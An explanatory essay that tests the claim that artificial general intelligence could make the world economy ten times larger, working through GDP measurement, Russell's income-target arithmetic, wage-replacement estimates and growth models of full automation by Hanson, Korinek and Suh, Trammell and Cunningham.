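# Could artificial general intelligence make the world economy ten times larger?

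## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at everything they do, whereas earlier systems matched them at one thing, such as chess. The economic argument depends on a strong form of AGI that, with robots, can do every task a person can do, at least as well. No such system exists yet. Some AI researchers and company leaders say that once one does, the world economy will grow to at least ten times its present size.

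Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. When a bakery sells a loaf for £3, GDP counts the £3 but not the flour, because the price of the loaf already covers it. The world's total is usually called gross world product, which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving describes as the number of people multiplied by their average income. A tenfold rise could therefore come from more people or from more income per person, known as GDP per head. If a village's population and bread output both double, its GDP doubles but its GDP per head stays the same. The claim about AGI is mostly about GDP per head.

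The claim also concerns real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes. If a bakery sells the same number of loaves at £6 instead of £3, its revenue doubles but its contribution to real GDP stays the same. Without this correction, a long period of inflation could make the economy appear ten times larger.

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts world GDP for 2026 at a little over $128 trillion at market exchange rates, based on the October 2026 forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Ten times that is about $1,280 trillion a year at today's prices. The dollar total has risen by roughly $20 trillion since 2023, or nearly 6 per cent a year, but much of that increase comes from higher prices. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that the IMF expects real growth of only 3.1 per cent in 2026. That rate weights countries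 by purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives them more weight in the average. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table at market exchange rates.

### Who says it, and in what words

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, derives a tenfold rise from what it would take to give everyone on Earth a respectable rich-country standard of living (the next section covers the calculation). The web page *Benefits of AGI* gives the same figure and compares it to world growth between 1820 and 2010. That comparison fits GDP per head much better than total GDP. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article on AI and growth, world output grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the 20th century, which amounts to a sixteenfold increase in that century alone.

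Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a forum in Saudi Arabia in May 2025 that the economy could become ten times its current size, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He addressed a G20 technology meeting in September 2026, but press accounts differ on what he multiplied by ten. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* reports that AI would add 20 to 30 per cent, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion, and that humanoid robots could make that growth ten times larger. This would add $200 trillion to $300 trillion and make the economy roughly three times its present size. A Chinese-language account from Hong Kong, 信報財經新聞's *AI+機械人丨馬斯克料全球經濟增長逾10倍 機械人生產力是人類5倍*, reports that the whole world economy would grow more than tenfold. The two versions differ by about $900 trillion a year.

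It is also unclear what Musk's 20 to 30 per cent measures, because TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg Musk make plea at G20 for more AI data centres* gives the figure as "per year". If he meant a one-off gain in annual world output, AI without robots would leave the economy at most 1.3 times its present size. If he meant growth at that rate every year, the economy would pass ten times its present size in 9 to 13 years, even without robots. At the same meeting Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, promised ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. No GDP statistic could confirm or refute that, because "impact" is neither a size nor a growth rate.

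*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for growth of something like 10 to 15 per cent a year. It also cites the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner for 30 per cent, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas for an economy that doubles, which it reads as 100 per cent a year. These are claims about growth rates rather than a tenfold increase, though any of these rates would make the economy ten times larger if it lasted long enough.

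### A level, a rate and an infinity

An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten, and writers on AI apply the phrase to quite different things.

The tenfold claim is that world GDP would rise from its current $128 trillion to at least $1,280 trillion, in today's prices. The claim includes no timeline.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at about 30 per cent a year instead of about 3. They call growth explosive if real world output in some year exceeds 130 per cent of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from disaster: an economy that loses 40 per cent of its output and then grows by 50 per cent is still 10 per cent below where it began. The 30 per cent threshold is more a round number than a precise multiple. Tom Davidson's earlier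 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses the same threshold, although it puts growth of GDP per head in the most advanced economies at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, which would make a tenfold increase 20 per cent.

Growth has accelerated by a factor of ten before. *Eureka all day long* puts world output growth at 0.1 per cent a year until 1700, 0.5 per cent from then until 1820, and 1.9 per cent by the end of the 19th century. But going from 3 to 30 per cent would add 27 percentage points to the growth rate, while all the acceleration since 1700 has added less than three.

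Growth of 30 per cent a year and a tenfold increase in the size of the economy can each occur without the other. One year of 30 per cent growth followed by a return to normal would count as explosive growth, but would leave the world 1.3 times as rich. Growth of 10 per cent a year, a third of what Erdil and Besiroglu's test requires, would make the economy ten times larger in about 24 years. Musk has made claims about both size and growth. In December 2025, seven months after his remark in Saudi Arabia, he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth possible in about five years, according to Benzinga (2025).

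Then there are models in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, even at 100 per cent a year. It takes a growth rate that itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Erdil and Besiroglu write the condition as

dY/dt ∝ Y^c, with c greater than 1,

where Y is output and dY/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. Take c = 2, chosen here for easy arithmetic, and start at 3 per cent a year. The growth rate now doubles whenever output doubles, so the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, the one after that about 4, and the whole endless series fits into 33 years. Output reaches ten times its starting level in year 30. Everything from there to infinity happens in the last three and a third years.

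A model in which output becomes infinite by a certain date can still be useful. It shows that the equation leaves out something that must slow growth before then. The economist Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, thinks the effects of AGI would be unprecedented but still expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually.

### From a growth rate to a tenfold level

An economy that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting this equal to ten and solving for t gives

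t = ln 10 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 10 is about 2.303.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to tenfold | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 78 | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 50 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 24 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 9 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 3.3 | 32,768 |

As the top row shows, at 3 per cent growth a year the world economy becomes ten times larger by about 2104 without AGI. A tenfold claim with no date is therefore nearly empty unless it means that AGI would make the economy ten times larger much sooner than that, or would make output ten times what it would otherwise have been.

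Moll and Imas recommend starting from the last column, by estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a great deal, and requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 per cent, and another 15 years at that pace would make the world a hundred times as rich as now. They add that growth will not jump overnight, so it would have to be even faster in the later years. If the world economy keeps growing at 3 per cent for the first five years, for instance, it must then grow by 24 per cent a year for ten years to become ten times larger on time.

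Thinking about levels guards against careless use of "30 per cent", since few people who use the figure have pictured an economy 51 times today's size in 15 years. It is weaker as evidence about what will happen. Moll and Imas are probably right that most people would name lower growth rates if asked about levels, but those people's intuitions come from a lifetime of growth at 2 or 3 per cent. Someone with a sound argument for 30 per cent need not give it up because the result looks strange. Moll and Imas grant that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They argue against a fast explosion because they expect the practical assumptions it depends on to fail.

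### The parts of a growth model

To argue about whether AGI could produce such growth, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital, labour and technology in use. A recipe is a fair comparison, if one imagines a recipe that also gives the number of loaves for any combination of bakers and ovens. The version that recurs most in this debate is the Cobb-Douglas function:

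Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α).

L is labour, the work of the bakers. K is capital, the lasting equipment, such as the ovens and the delivery van, that people make in order to produce other things. The exponent α sets how much output responds to labour. Under competition it also equals the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. If the bakery has £100 left after paying for flour and other supplies, and spends £60 of it on wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also start with 60 per cent in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Cunningham uses two-thirds, and Erdil and Besiroglu use 70 per cent.

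With an exponent of two-thirds on labour, doubling the number of bakers without adding ovens raises output by 59 per cent, because 2^(2/3) is 1.59. (Cunningham's draft gives a rise of one-third for the same doubling, which looks like a slip.) Ten times as many bakers using the same ovens bake only 4.6 times as much bread. A tenfold increase in the workforce, human or artificial, is therefore not enough to make the economy ten times larger unless the number of ovens also grows or the recipe improves.

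A stands for this kind of improvement, called total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. If the same bakers with the same ovens make more loaves because somebody has found a better order in which to bake them, TFP has risen.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If machine kneading becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to hand kneading, and bakers respond by raising the ratio of machine to hand kneading by 2 per cent, the elasticity is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. Ovens and flour are complements, because extra ovens can't make up for a lack of flour. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticity between labour and capital is exactly one. Much of the dispute over AGI is about the size of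 this elasticity, because it determines whether abundant, cheap machine work can make up for whatever remains scarce.

### What "every task" includes

Cunningham defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including tasks that require rare skills and physical tasks done through a robot. Many other writers mean something narrower. *Eureka all day long* defines AGI as AI that outperforms most people at most desk jobs, and Silicon Valley's enthusiasts expect AGI in this sense to lift growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues model the automation of cognitive work only.

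In the bakery, desk-work AI takes the orders, keeps the accounts and designs new recipes, perhaps at almost no cost, but somebody still has to load the oven. If desk work and oven work are complements, the number of people who can work an oven soon limits bread output, however good the software becomes. If robots can do the oven work and also build more robots and ovens, the limit becomes materials and energy. In both versions of his G20 figures, Musk attributes a gain of tens of per cent to AI alone and reaches the factor of ten only after adding humanoid robots. Forecasts for desk-work AI and for full AGI may therefore differ greatly without contradicting each other.

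A different approach defines AGI by its economic effects. Imas, who now works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, has worked with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg to define capability thresholds, including "minimal AGI", by how they transform the economy. This approach is useful for tracking change as it happens, but it would be a poor starting point for testing the tenfold claim, because it makes economic transformation part of the definition of AGI.

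Even with an agreed definition, people on opposite sides often answer different questions. Cunningham asks what would happen if AGI existed, and allows that it may be centuries away. Moll and Imas ask what will happen in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in that time, and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. One could accept both positions. Their actual disagreement is about how quickly output would rise once machines could do the work. Cunningham argues that growth would be enormous even if the technology spread very slowly, while Moll and Imas expect automation to reach much of the economy late, and some of it perhaps not at all.

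## How is the tenfold figure worked out from current GDP?

The best-known version of the calculation comes from Russell's essay *If We Succeed* (2022). Russell considers raising everyone on Earth, sustainably, to a standard of living that a developed country would consider respectable. He sets that standard at the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Reaching it worldwide would raise world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, which is 9.9 times as much.

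### From one person's income to a world total

Russell doesn't show how he gets from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, but the steps are easy to reconstruct from population and average income. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2017, close to the date of his starting figure. That makes $76 trillion equal to $10,000 per person and $750 trillion equal to about $99,000. The factor of ten is therefore the ratio of a comfortable American income to the world average.

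The factor depends on the income target. A target of $50,000 per person would have required a world economy of $380 trillion, a fivefold rise, and $200,000 per person would have required a twentyfold one. The calculation doesn't take into account what machines can do, so the answer would be the same if human workers produced the extra output. The tenfold figure is the growth needed to reach a chosen income, and it doesn't show whether that growth is achievable. Growth models of full automation work in the opposite direction. They start from the available machines and materials and calculate how much output these could produce.

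An output of $750 trillion gives everyone the target income only if people share it equally. If the $99,000 is meant as household income, the GDP required would be higher, because GDP includes investment and government services, which households don't receive as income.

### What the extra income would be worth today

Russell next converts the yearly gain into a single sum, its net present value. The idea is that £100 today is worth more than £100 next year, because today's £100 can earn interest in the meantime. At 5 per cent, £100 due in a year is worth £95.24 now and £100 due in two years is worth £90.70. Economists call this reduction discounting. If a bakery's profit rises by £100 a year for ever, the value of the bakery goes up by

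100/1.05 + 100/1.05² + 100/1.05³ + … = 100/0.05 = £2,000.

The series never ends, but its terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite.

For the world, the extra income is 750 − 76 = $674 trillion a year, and 674/0.05 = $13,480 trillion. This rounds to Russell's $13.5 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), or about 177 years of world output at the starting level.

The result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 3 per cent the same income is worth $22.5 quadrillion, and at 8 per cent $8.4 quadrillion. Reasonable people use rates across that range, and a world ten times richer might justify a high one, since an extra dollar would matter less to richer people. The discount rate does not affect the tenfold figure itself, and since these values are calculated from that figure, they are not evidence for it.

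The value also depends heavily on timing, because at a 5 per cent discount rate half of the $13.5 quadrillion comes from the first 14 years. Russell gives $9.4 quadrillion if the technology is phased in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion over twenty, but he doesn't say what growth path he assumed. If world GDP grew at a constant rate from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, the values would be about $9.7 quadrillion and $7.1 quadrillion. Equal yearly additions would give $10.6 quadrillion and $8.5 quadrillion, so he probably assumed something like constant growth. That means growth of 26 per cent a year for ten years or 12 per cent a year for twenty.

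He also compares the richer world with one where GDP stays at $76 trillion for ever. At 3 per cent growth, the world would reach $750 trillion without AGI in about 77 years, and the gain would be zero from then on. Counting only the gap up to that date gives $11.6 quadrillion. The correction is modest because discounting already makes the distant years nearly worthless.

Russell presented the figure to the US Senate in July 2023. The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* gives a "roughly" tenfold increase in global GDP and a net present value of about $14 quadrillion, rounded up from 13.5. In his opening statement, published as *AI Regulation* (2023), he called this "a cash value of at least 14 quadrillion dollars". "At least" is hard to defend at his discount rate, because $13.5 quadrillion is the value if the entire gain arrives at once, and his own phase-ins lower it. "Cash value" is also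 a poor description, because the sum is the extra income of everybody on Earth, and AI companies could collect only part of it. Russell explains the flow of money into AI by comparing the sum to a magnet in the future that pulls investors forward, but an investor's incentive depends on the share that investor expects to receive.

### What the goal takes for granted

Russell thinks the goal is achievable because it needs no revolutionary inventions. General-purpose AI would use existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. Building a bridge now takes specialists from several disciplines, organised into layers of contractors and subcontractors. With AGI, he argues, everyone could in principle call on an organisation of software agents and robots that could design and build the bridge, improve crop yields or cook dinner for a hundred guests.

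This is a better argument than the arithmetic. About 40 million Americans already live at or above the target level, so existing technology can clearly provide it for that many people. It is less clear that it can do so for more than 8 billion. Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. In his written testimony, he adds that AI can help people use land and raw materials more efficiently but cannot create more of them, and that he expects competition for them to increase.

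He also assumes that people share the technology and that it is safe. He warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard it, and that economic incentives may sometimes slow its spread. Most of the 2022 essay is about why AI built in the present way may escape human control, and the summary of his testimony links the benefits only to "(safe) AGI". The $750 trillion is what the world could have if all of this went well, and he gives no probability for it.

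Russell points out that world GDP per head also rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. That is growth of only 1.2 per cent a year, and it took railways, electricity, cars, telephones, computers and much else that nobody had in 1820. Another tenfold rise through AGI would not require comparable inventions, so it should be faster, since copying is quicker than inventing. But people spent much of those 190 years building things they already knew how to build, such as roads, power stations and whole cities, and that kind of construction would still take time.

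China's growth gives some evidence of how fast an economy can expand by adopting technology that richer countries already have, since much of its growth came that way. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China's real growth at an average of 8.3 per cent a year from 2008 to 2017. At that rate a tenfold rise takes 29 years, so even Russell's slower phase-in would require the whole world to grow faster than China did in that decade. The same tables show Guyana growing much faster, with real GDP rising to about six and a half times its earlier level in the six years to 2025. But Guyana had found oil that it could sell to other countries, and the world as a whole has no outside customers.

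### Correcting for lower prices in poorer countries

Russell's starting figure of $76 trillion is at market exchange rates, which is the wrong measure for his purpose. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and $3 in Lagos, the Lagos haircut adds a tenth as much to world GDP at market exchange rates, even though the service is the same. Purchasing power parity (PPP) values the two haircuts at about the same price. Since the target is an American standard of living at American prices, the starting figure should use comparable prices too.

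The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) puts world output for 2017 at $82.0 trillion at market exchange rates and $124.7 trillion at PPP. Russell's $750 trillion is 9.1 times the first figure but only 6.0 times the second. This difference, a factor of about 1.5, comes from price differences between countries. As people in Lagos became as rich as people in Chicago, their haircuts would come to cost about as much, and world GDP in dollars would rise even if the number of haircuts stayed the same. The actual increase in goods and services would be about sixfold. Real GDP at fixed prices and fixed market exchange rates would rise by even less, because that measure gives more weight to rich countries, which would grow the least.

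The figures also need updating. American prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so Russell's $99,000 is about $132,000 in today's money. Giving that to all of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would take about $1,090 trillion a year. That is 8.5 times world output in 2026 at market exchange rates ($128 trillion), or 4.9 times output at PPP ($223 trillion in the IMF's April projection).

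| Goal | World output needed | Multiple at market exchange rates | Multiple at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's goal, against 2017 output | $750 trillion | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| The same living standard, against 2026 output | about $1,090 trillion | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Today's average US GDP per head, against 2026 output | about $785 trillion | 6.1 | 3.5 |

The second row keeps the target at the 2017 living standard. The living standard at the 88th percentile of Americans has risen since then, so a target based on today's 88th percentile would need a somewhat larger multiple.

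The last row uses Voronoi's figure of $32.64 trillion for US GDP in 2026, or about $95,000 per person. Raising the whole world to that average would take three and a half times today's world output at PPP. A tenfold rise at PPP would bring world GDP per person to about $268,000 a year, nearly three times the current US average.

Russell's argument about spreading existing technology supports a fivefold or sixfold increase in what people actually get. A tenfold increase would require a living standard well above the one he chose, and the 40 million Americans who already enjoy his chosen standard are not evidence that the world could go that far beyond it.

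### Adding up the wages that AI could replace

Another very large estimate starts from the wages of people whose work AI might do. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) says that many heads of AI labs and their investors believe the first lab to reach AGI will capture roughly what employers now pay white-collar workers, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. Graylin, a technology executive who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, thinks they are wrong.

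Graylin's main evidence is a document that Musk's company SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, filed in May 2026 before offering its shares to the public. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia. A total addressable market is the maximum revenue available, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the total, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", or AI sold to businesses. The world market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so Graylin infers that the rest must be wages. This is his reading of the filing, but it is hard to think of anything else large enough to fill a gap of about $17 trillion.

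Even taken at face value, SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market is far less than a tenfold rise would require. It equals roughly a quarter of the GDP of the countries it covers, which is about $107 trillion for the world without China. The market also can't simply be added to that GDP, because AI that a bakery buys to keep its accounts is an input, like flour, and GDP doesn't count inputs separately from the final product.

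A more basic problem is that wages are already part of GDP. If AI took over all white-collar work tomorrow at no cost and nothing else changed, it would produce the same accounts and contracts. The $30 trillion that used to go to staff would go to shareholders, AI companies or customers instead, and world GDP would still be $128 trillion.

Output rises only if the displaced workers produce something else. If they all found work as valuable as their old jobs, world GDP would reach $158 trillion, or 1.23 times its present size. If every worker on Earth were displaced and found equally valuable work, GDP would reach 1.6 times its present size, given a labour share of 60 per cent. Even if wages made up all of GDP, it would only double.

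AI companies also probably wouldn't collect the wages they replaced. Suppose an accountant charges £1,000 for a tax return, of which £600 pays for staff time, and AI can do the staff's work at a running cost of £10. The first firm to switch might keep most of the £590 it saves, but as rivals switch too and undercut it, the price of the tax return approaches £410. Competition between AI developers similarly pushes the price of the AI towards £10. The developer therefore earns about £10 from this tax return, rather than the £600 expected if the AI market is estimated from wages, and the customer saves about £590.

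If there were only one developer, though, it could charge the accountant almost £600. Who benefits would therefore depend on whether the technology is hoarded, as Russell warns. Graylin expects competition to win, partly because he thinks Chinese labs can make a profit at a tenth of American training costs even while giving their models away. He also cites a study of 51 corporate AI projects that he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson. Where AI agents worked alone and passed only some cases to a person, the median productivity gain was 71 per cent, and he argues that the firms using the AI, not the labs, kept that gain. His reasoning about competition is more convincing than this evidence, because the study covered only successful projects and a productivity figure doesn't show who ended up with the money.

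Graylin uses falling prices to dispute Musk's claim that AI will make the US economy ten times larger in a decade. He argues that if bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf will fall towards 40 cents and bread's contribution to GDP in dollars will collapse. But with his numbers that contribution stays the same, since ten loaves at 40 cents bring in the same $4. More importantly, real GDP is measured at constant prices, so bread's contribution to it would rise tenfold. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will earn tens of trillions of dollars, but it does not count against a tenfold rise in real GDP.

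The bread example does point to a gap in the wage method, which counts only the office work people pay for today, at today's wages. When work becomes very cheap, people use far more of it. A shopkeeper who could never afford a lawyer, for example, might have every contract checked. A tenfold rise in output depends on this kind of expansion. In the Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.6 on labour, producing ten times as much with the same capital and technology takes 10^(1/0.6), or about 46 times as much labour. AI and robots would have to do about 45 times the work of the entire human workforce today, or less if they also built more factories and tools.

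## What do growth models predict if machines can do all work?

Machines able to do 45 times the work of today's labour force could also build factories, tools and more machines. Growth models describe this kind of feedback, in which an economy uses part of its output to produce more. The feedback weakens in an ordinary economy, but it does not have to if machines can do all the work.

### Why more capital is not enough

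The usual starting point is economist Robert Solow's 1956 model. It can use the Cobb-Douglas function, which is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3) when the labour share is two-thirds.

A bakery with ten times as many ovens and the same number of bakers produces only about 2.2 times as much bread (10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15). To produce ten times as much, it would need a thousand times as many ovens with the same bakers, or about 32 times as many bakers with the same ovens (10^(3/2) ≈ 31.6). If ovens and bakers increase together, ten times as many of each is enough. These figures assume a labour share of two thirds, while the earlier figure of 46 assumed 60 per cent.

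The number of ovens can grow much faster than the number of bakers, because people can save part of their income and spend it on equipment. Suppose they save 25 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and every £3 of capital yields £1 of output a year. At first, capital grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 per cent a year. But each extra oven adds less bread than the one before, because the same bakers have more ovens to look after. Once £1 of output takes £5 of capital, the 25p that people save only replaces the 25p of capital that wears out, and growth stops. By then output is 29 per cent higher than at the start.

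In Solow's model, output per head can therefore keep growing only if technology keeps improving.

### When machines replace workers perfectly

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what changes under full automation. They begin with the extreme case, in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

Y = A × K + B × L.

Here A is the output of one unit of capital working without people, rather than total factor productivity as before, and B is the output of one worker. The equation adds the machines' output to the workers' output. Since output can take the form of more machines, Trammell and Korinek also describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

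Let s be the share of output that people save and d the share of capital that wears out each year. The yearly change in capital is then

s × (AK + BL) − dK.

Dividing by K gives capital's growth rate, sA − d + sBL/K. If the number of people stays the same while machines multiply, the last term shrinks towards zero and the growth rate settles at

sA − d.

Output eventually grows at the same rate. This rate doesn't fall as capital accumulates, because each additional robot supplies its own labour and is as productive as the first.

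The result depends heavily on the numbers. The ones in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Saving rate (s) | Output per unit of capital (A) | Wear per year (d) | Long-run growth per year | Years to tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% | 70 |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 13 |
| 25% | 1 | 20% | 5% | 47 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 5% | 11.7% | 21 |

The top row has the same saving, wear and output per unit of capital as the Solow example, so growth starts at the same 3.3 per cent, but now it continues for ever. Full automation removes the diminishing returns, but it doesn't guarantee faster growth than today's. Faster growth requires machines that reproduce themselves quickly, as in the second row, or much more saving. The third row assumes that machines last only about five years, which may be realistic for computer chips.

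If income shifts from wages to capital, the saving rate could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek point out that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live mainly on wages, so the shift could raise the rate. But they also cite models in which retired people hold most of the capital and spend it, which could lower the rate.

Machines might also become able to make other machines before they can replace people in making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek describe one version of this case in which capital grows rapidly and workers keep a constant share of income from consumer goods. If capital's share of that income is one-third, capital growth of 20 per cent a year raises consumption by only about 6.7 per cent a year, and consumption takes 36 years to grow tenfold. They set this version aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly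 one.

### How fast machines could make machines

Government statistics give some idea of how quickly machines could reproduce themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on growth after AGI, combines US tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. This gives the fastest rate the economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output beyond what is needed for replacement went into expansion.

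With today's production methods and the cost of the robots included, the growth rate is 0.56 a year, doubling the economy about every 15 months. Running all equipment day and night raises the rate to 0.79, which doubles the economy in less than 11 months. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also gets a doubling roughly every year from US input-output tables, but it relies on the same kind of data, so it adds little independent support.

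The present economy could not start growing at that speed, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and relatively little machinery and metal. The second essay in *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift in production toward machinery and metal, using energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy. If everyone's consumption stays at today's level, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and reaches eight times its starting level in 7.7 years.

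These times assume that new equipment works immediately and that a planner steers every industry along the fastest path. With a one-year construction delay and saving limited to 30 per cent of GDP, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and the second comes more than ten years after the start, even if equipment runs day and night. A tenfold rise would take longer. No real economy has such a planner, so these times are closer to a lower limit than a forecast.

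The tables are good evidence that materials and equipment would allow growth far above 3 per cent. They aren't evidence that robots will be able to do the work, because they describe factories with people in them. AI Frontiers argues that AI capable of cognitive work could do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is relatively easy to build. The 15-month doubling depends on AI being able to do that physical work.

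### From Hanson to Korinek and Suh

In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson told a mailing list that he had worked out how machines that could substitute for people would affect economic growth. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he said growth rates could easily rise "by an order of magnitude or more". His 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets out the model in full.

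Hanson starts with a Cobb-Douglas function that has exponents of 0.25 on labour, 0.02 on ordinary computers and 0.5 on other capital. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. With people doing the work, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year.

Once computers are cheap enough to do human jobs, labour becomes something that people can buy at computer prices. Its exponent joins that of computers, making 0.27, and the growth rate becomes

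(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

The numerator adds up the improvements in technology and computers, and dividing by 0.23 accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy builds. Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If only humans do a few of the jobs, with an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson calls these parameter values conservative, and in some respects they are. The exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. But the jump in growth depends entirely on how fast computers get cheaper. If their price stopped falling when they became able to do human jobs, the formula would give growth of 1%/0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same rate as before machine intelligence. If their price halved every four years, growth would be about 25 per cent.

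In the simplest version of Hanson's model, all jobs become automatable at the same moment. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models gradual automation instead. It divides work into very small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines become able to do steadily harder tasks over time. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output.

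In Korinek and Suh's model, people always have work left to do if there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be. Output then grows by about 2 per cent a year, much as in rich countries over the past century. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh run one scenario in which this takes 20 years and another in which it takes five, based on a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Both end with steady growth of 18 per cent a year, enough for a tenfold rise in about 14 years. Their baseline model treats all production as cognitive tasks, so physical work cannot slow growth.

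The 18 per cent is again sA − d. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and d at 0.1, and their households choose to save 56 per cent of income, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1. This value of A is not especially high, since saving all output would give growth of 40 per cent, less than the 56 per cent from the US industry tables. But the 18 per cent depends on households saving much more than they do at the start of the simulation, when they save about 21.5 per cent of income, just enough to replace worn-out capital. If they kept saving at that rate after full automation, long-run growth would be 0.8 per cent a year, slower than before AGI.

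Households in the model save more because capital now earns 40 per cent a year after depreciation. Many real people and companies would surely save more at that return too, but it is uncertain whether they would save more than half of all income, which Korinek and Suh's growth figure depends on.

With their parameters, output would rise by only 31 per cent if every task became automatable overnight and the capital stock stayed the same, because the existing machines would be spread across more tasks. The rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from building more machines. In another of their illustrations, going from no automation to full automation doubles output if the machines can do as much work as the people, and multiplies it by eleven if the machines can do ten times as much.

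### An AI workforce that doubles every year

Cunningham derives very fast growth without changing the production function. He treats AGI as extra workers, counting each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 as one worker. He starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of these chips he expects to exist in 2030, and doubles the number every year. If they all worked in the United States, he says, the country's effective labour force would also roughly double each year.

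GDP would then rise by 59 per cent a year before any increase in capital. Using his draft's figure of a third therefore makes the result too low.

A different shortcut, treating the whole workforce as doubling each year, makes projected growth too fast at first. The United States has about 170 million human workers. If 100 million AI workers join them in 2030 and only the AI workers double each year, the combined workforce grows by 37 per cent in the first year after 2030 and by 82 per cent in the fourth, and only later comes close to doubling.

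The US economy would still grow tenfold within six years. If capital kept pace with labour, this would require 1.7 billion human and AI workers combined, a total reached in about four years. With capital fixed, it would require 5.4 billion, which would take less than six years. For the world, with about 3.7 billion human workers, the corresponding times are roughly eight and ten years. Diminishing returns to labour add only about two years in each case because the AI workforce doubles every year.

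Cunningham gives a similar answer to the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only about 3.5 per cent of the gap each year, a rate at which a fixed gap would take 20 years to halve. After five years potential output is 32 times the starting level, so closing 3.5 per cent of the gap in a year adds more than the whole original economy. On these assumptions, actual output passes ten times its starting level after about seven and a half years, compared with a little over three if businesses adopted the technology immediately.

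This reply is weaker than it looks, because when actual output reaches ten times its starting level, potential output is nearly 200 times that level. An economy only ten times its original size would have had to pay for the chips and robots that make this potential output possible, even though most of it was unused. Few investors would keep doubling their orders for machines that most businesses had not begun to use.

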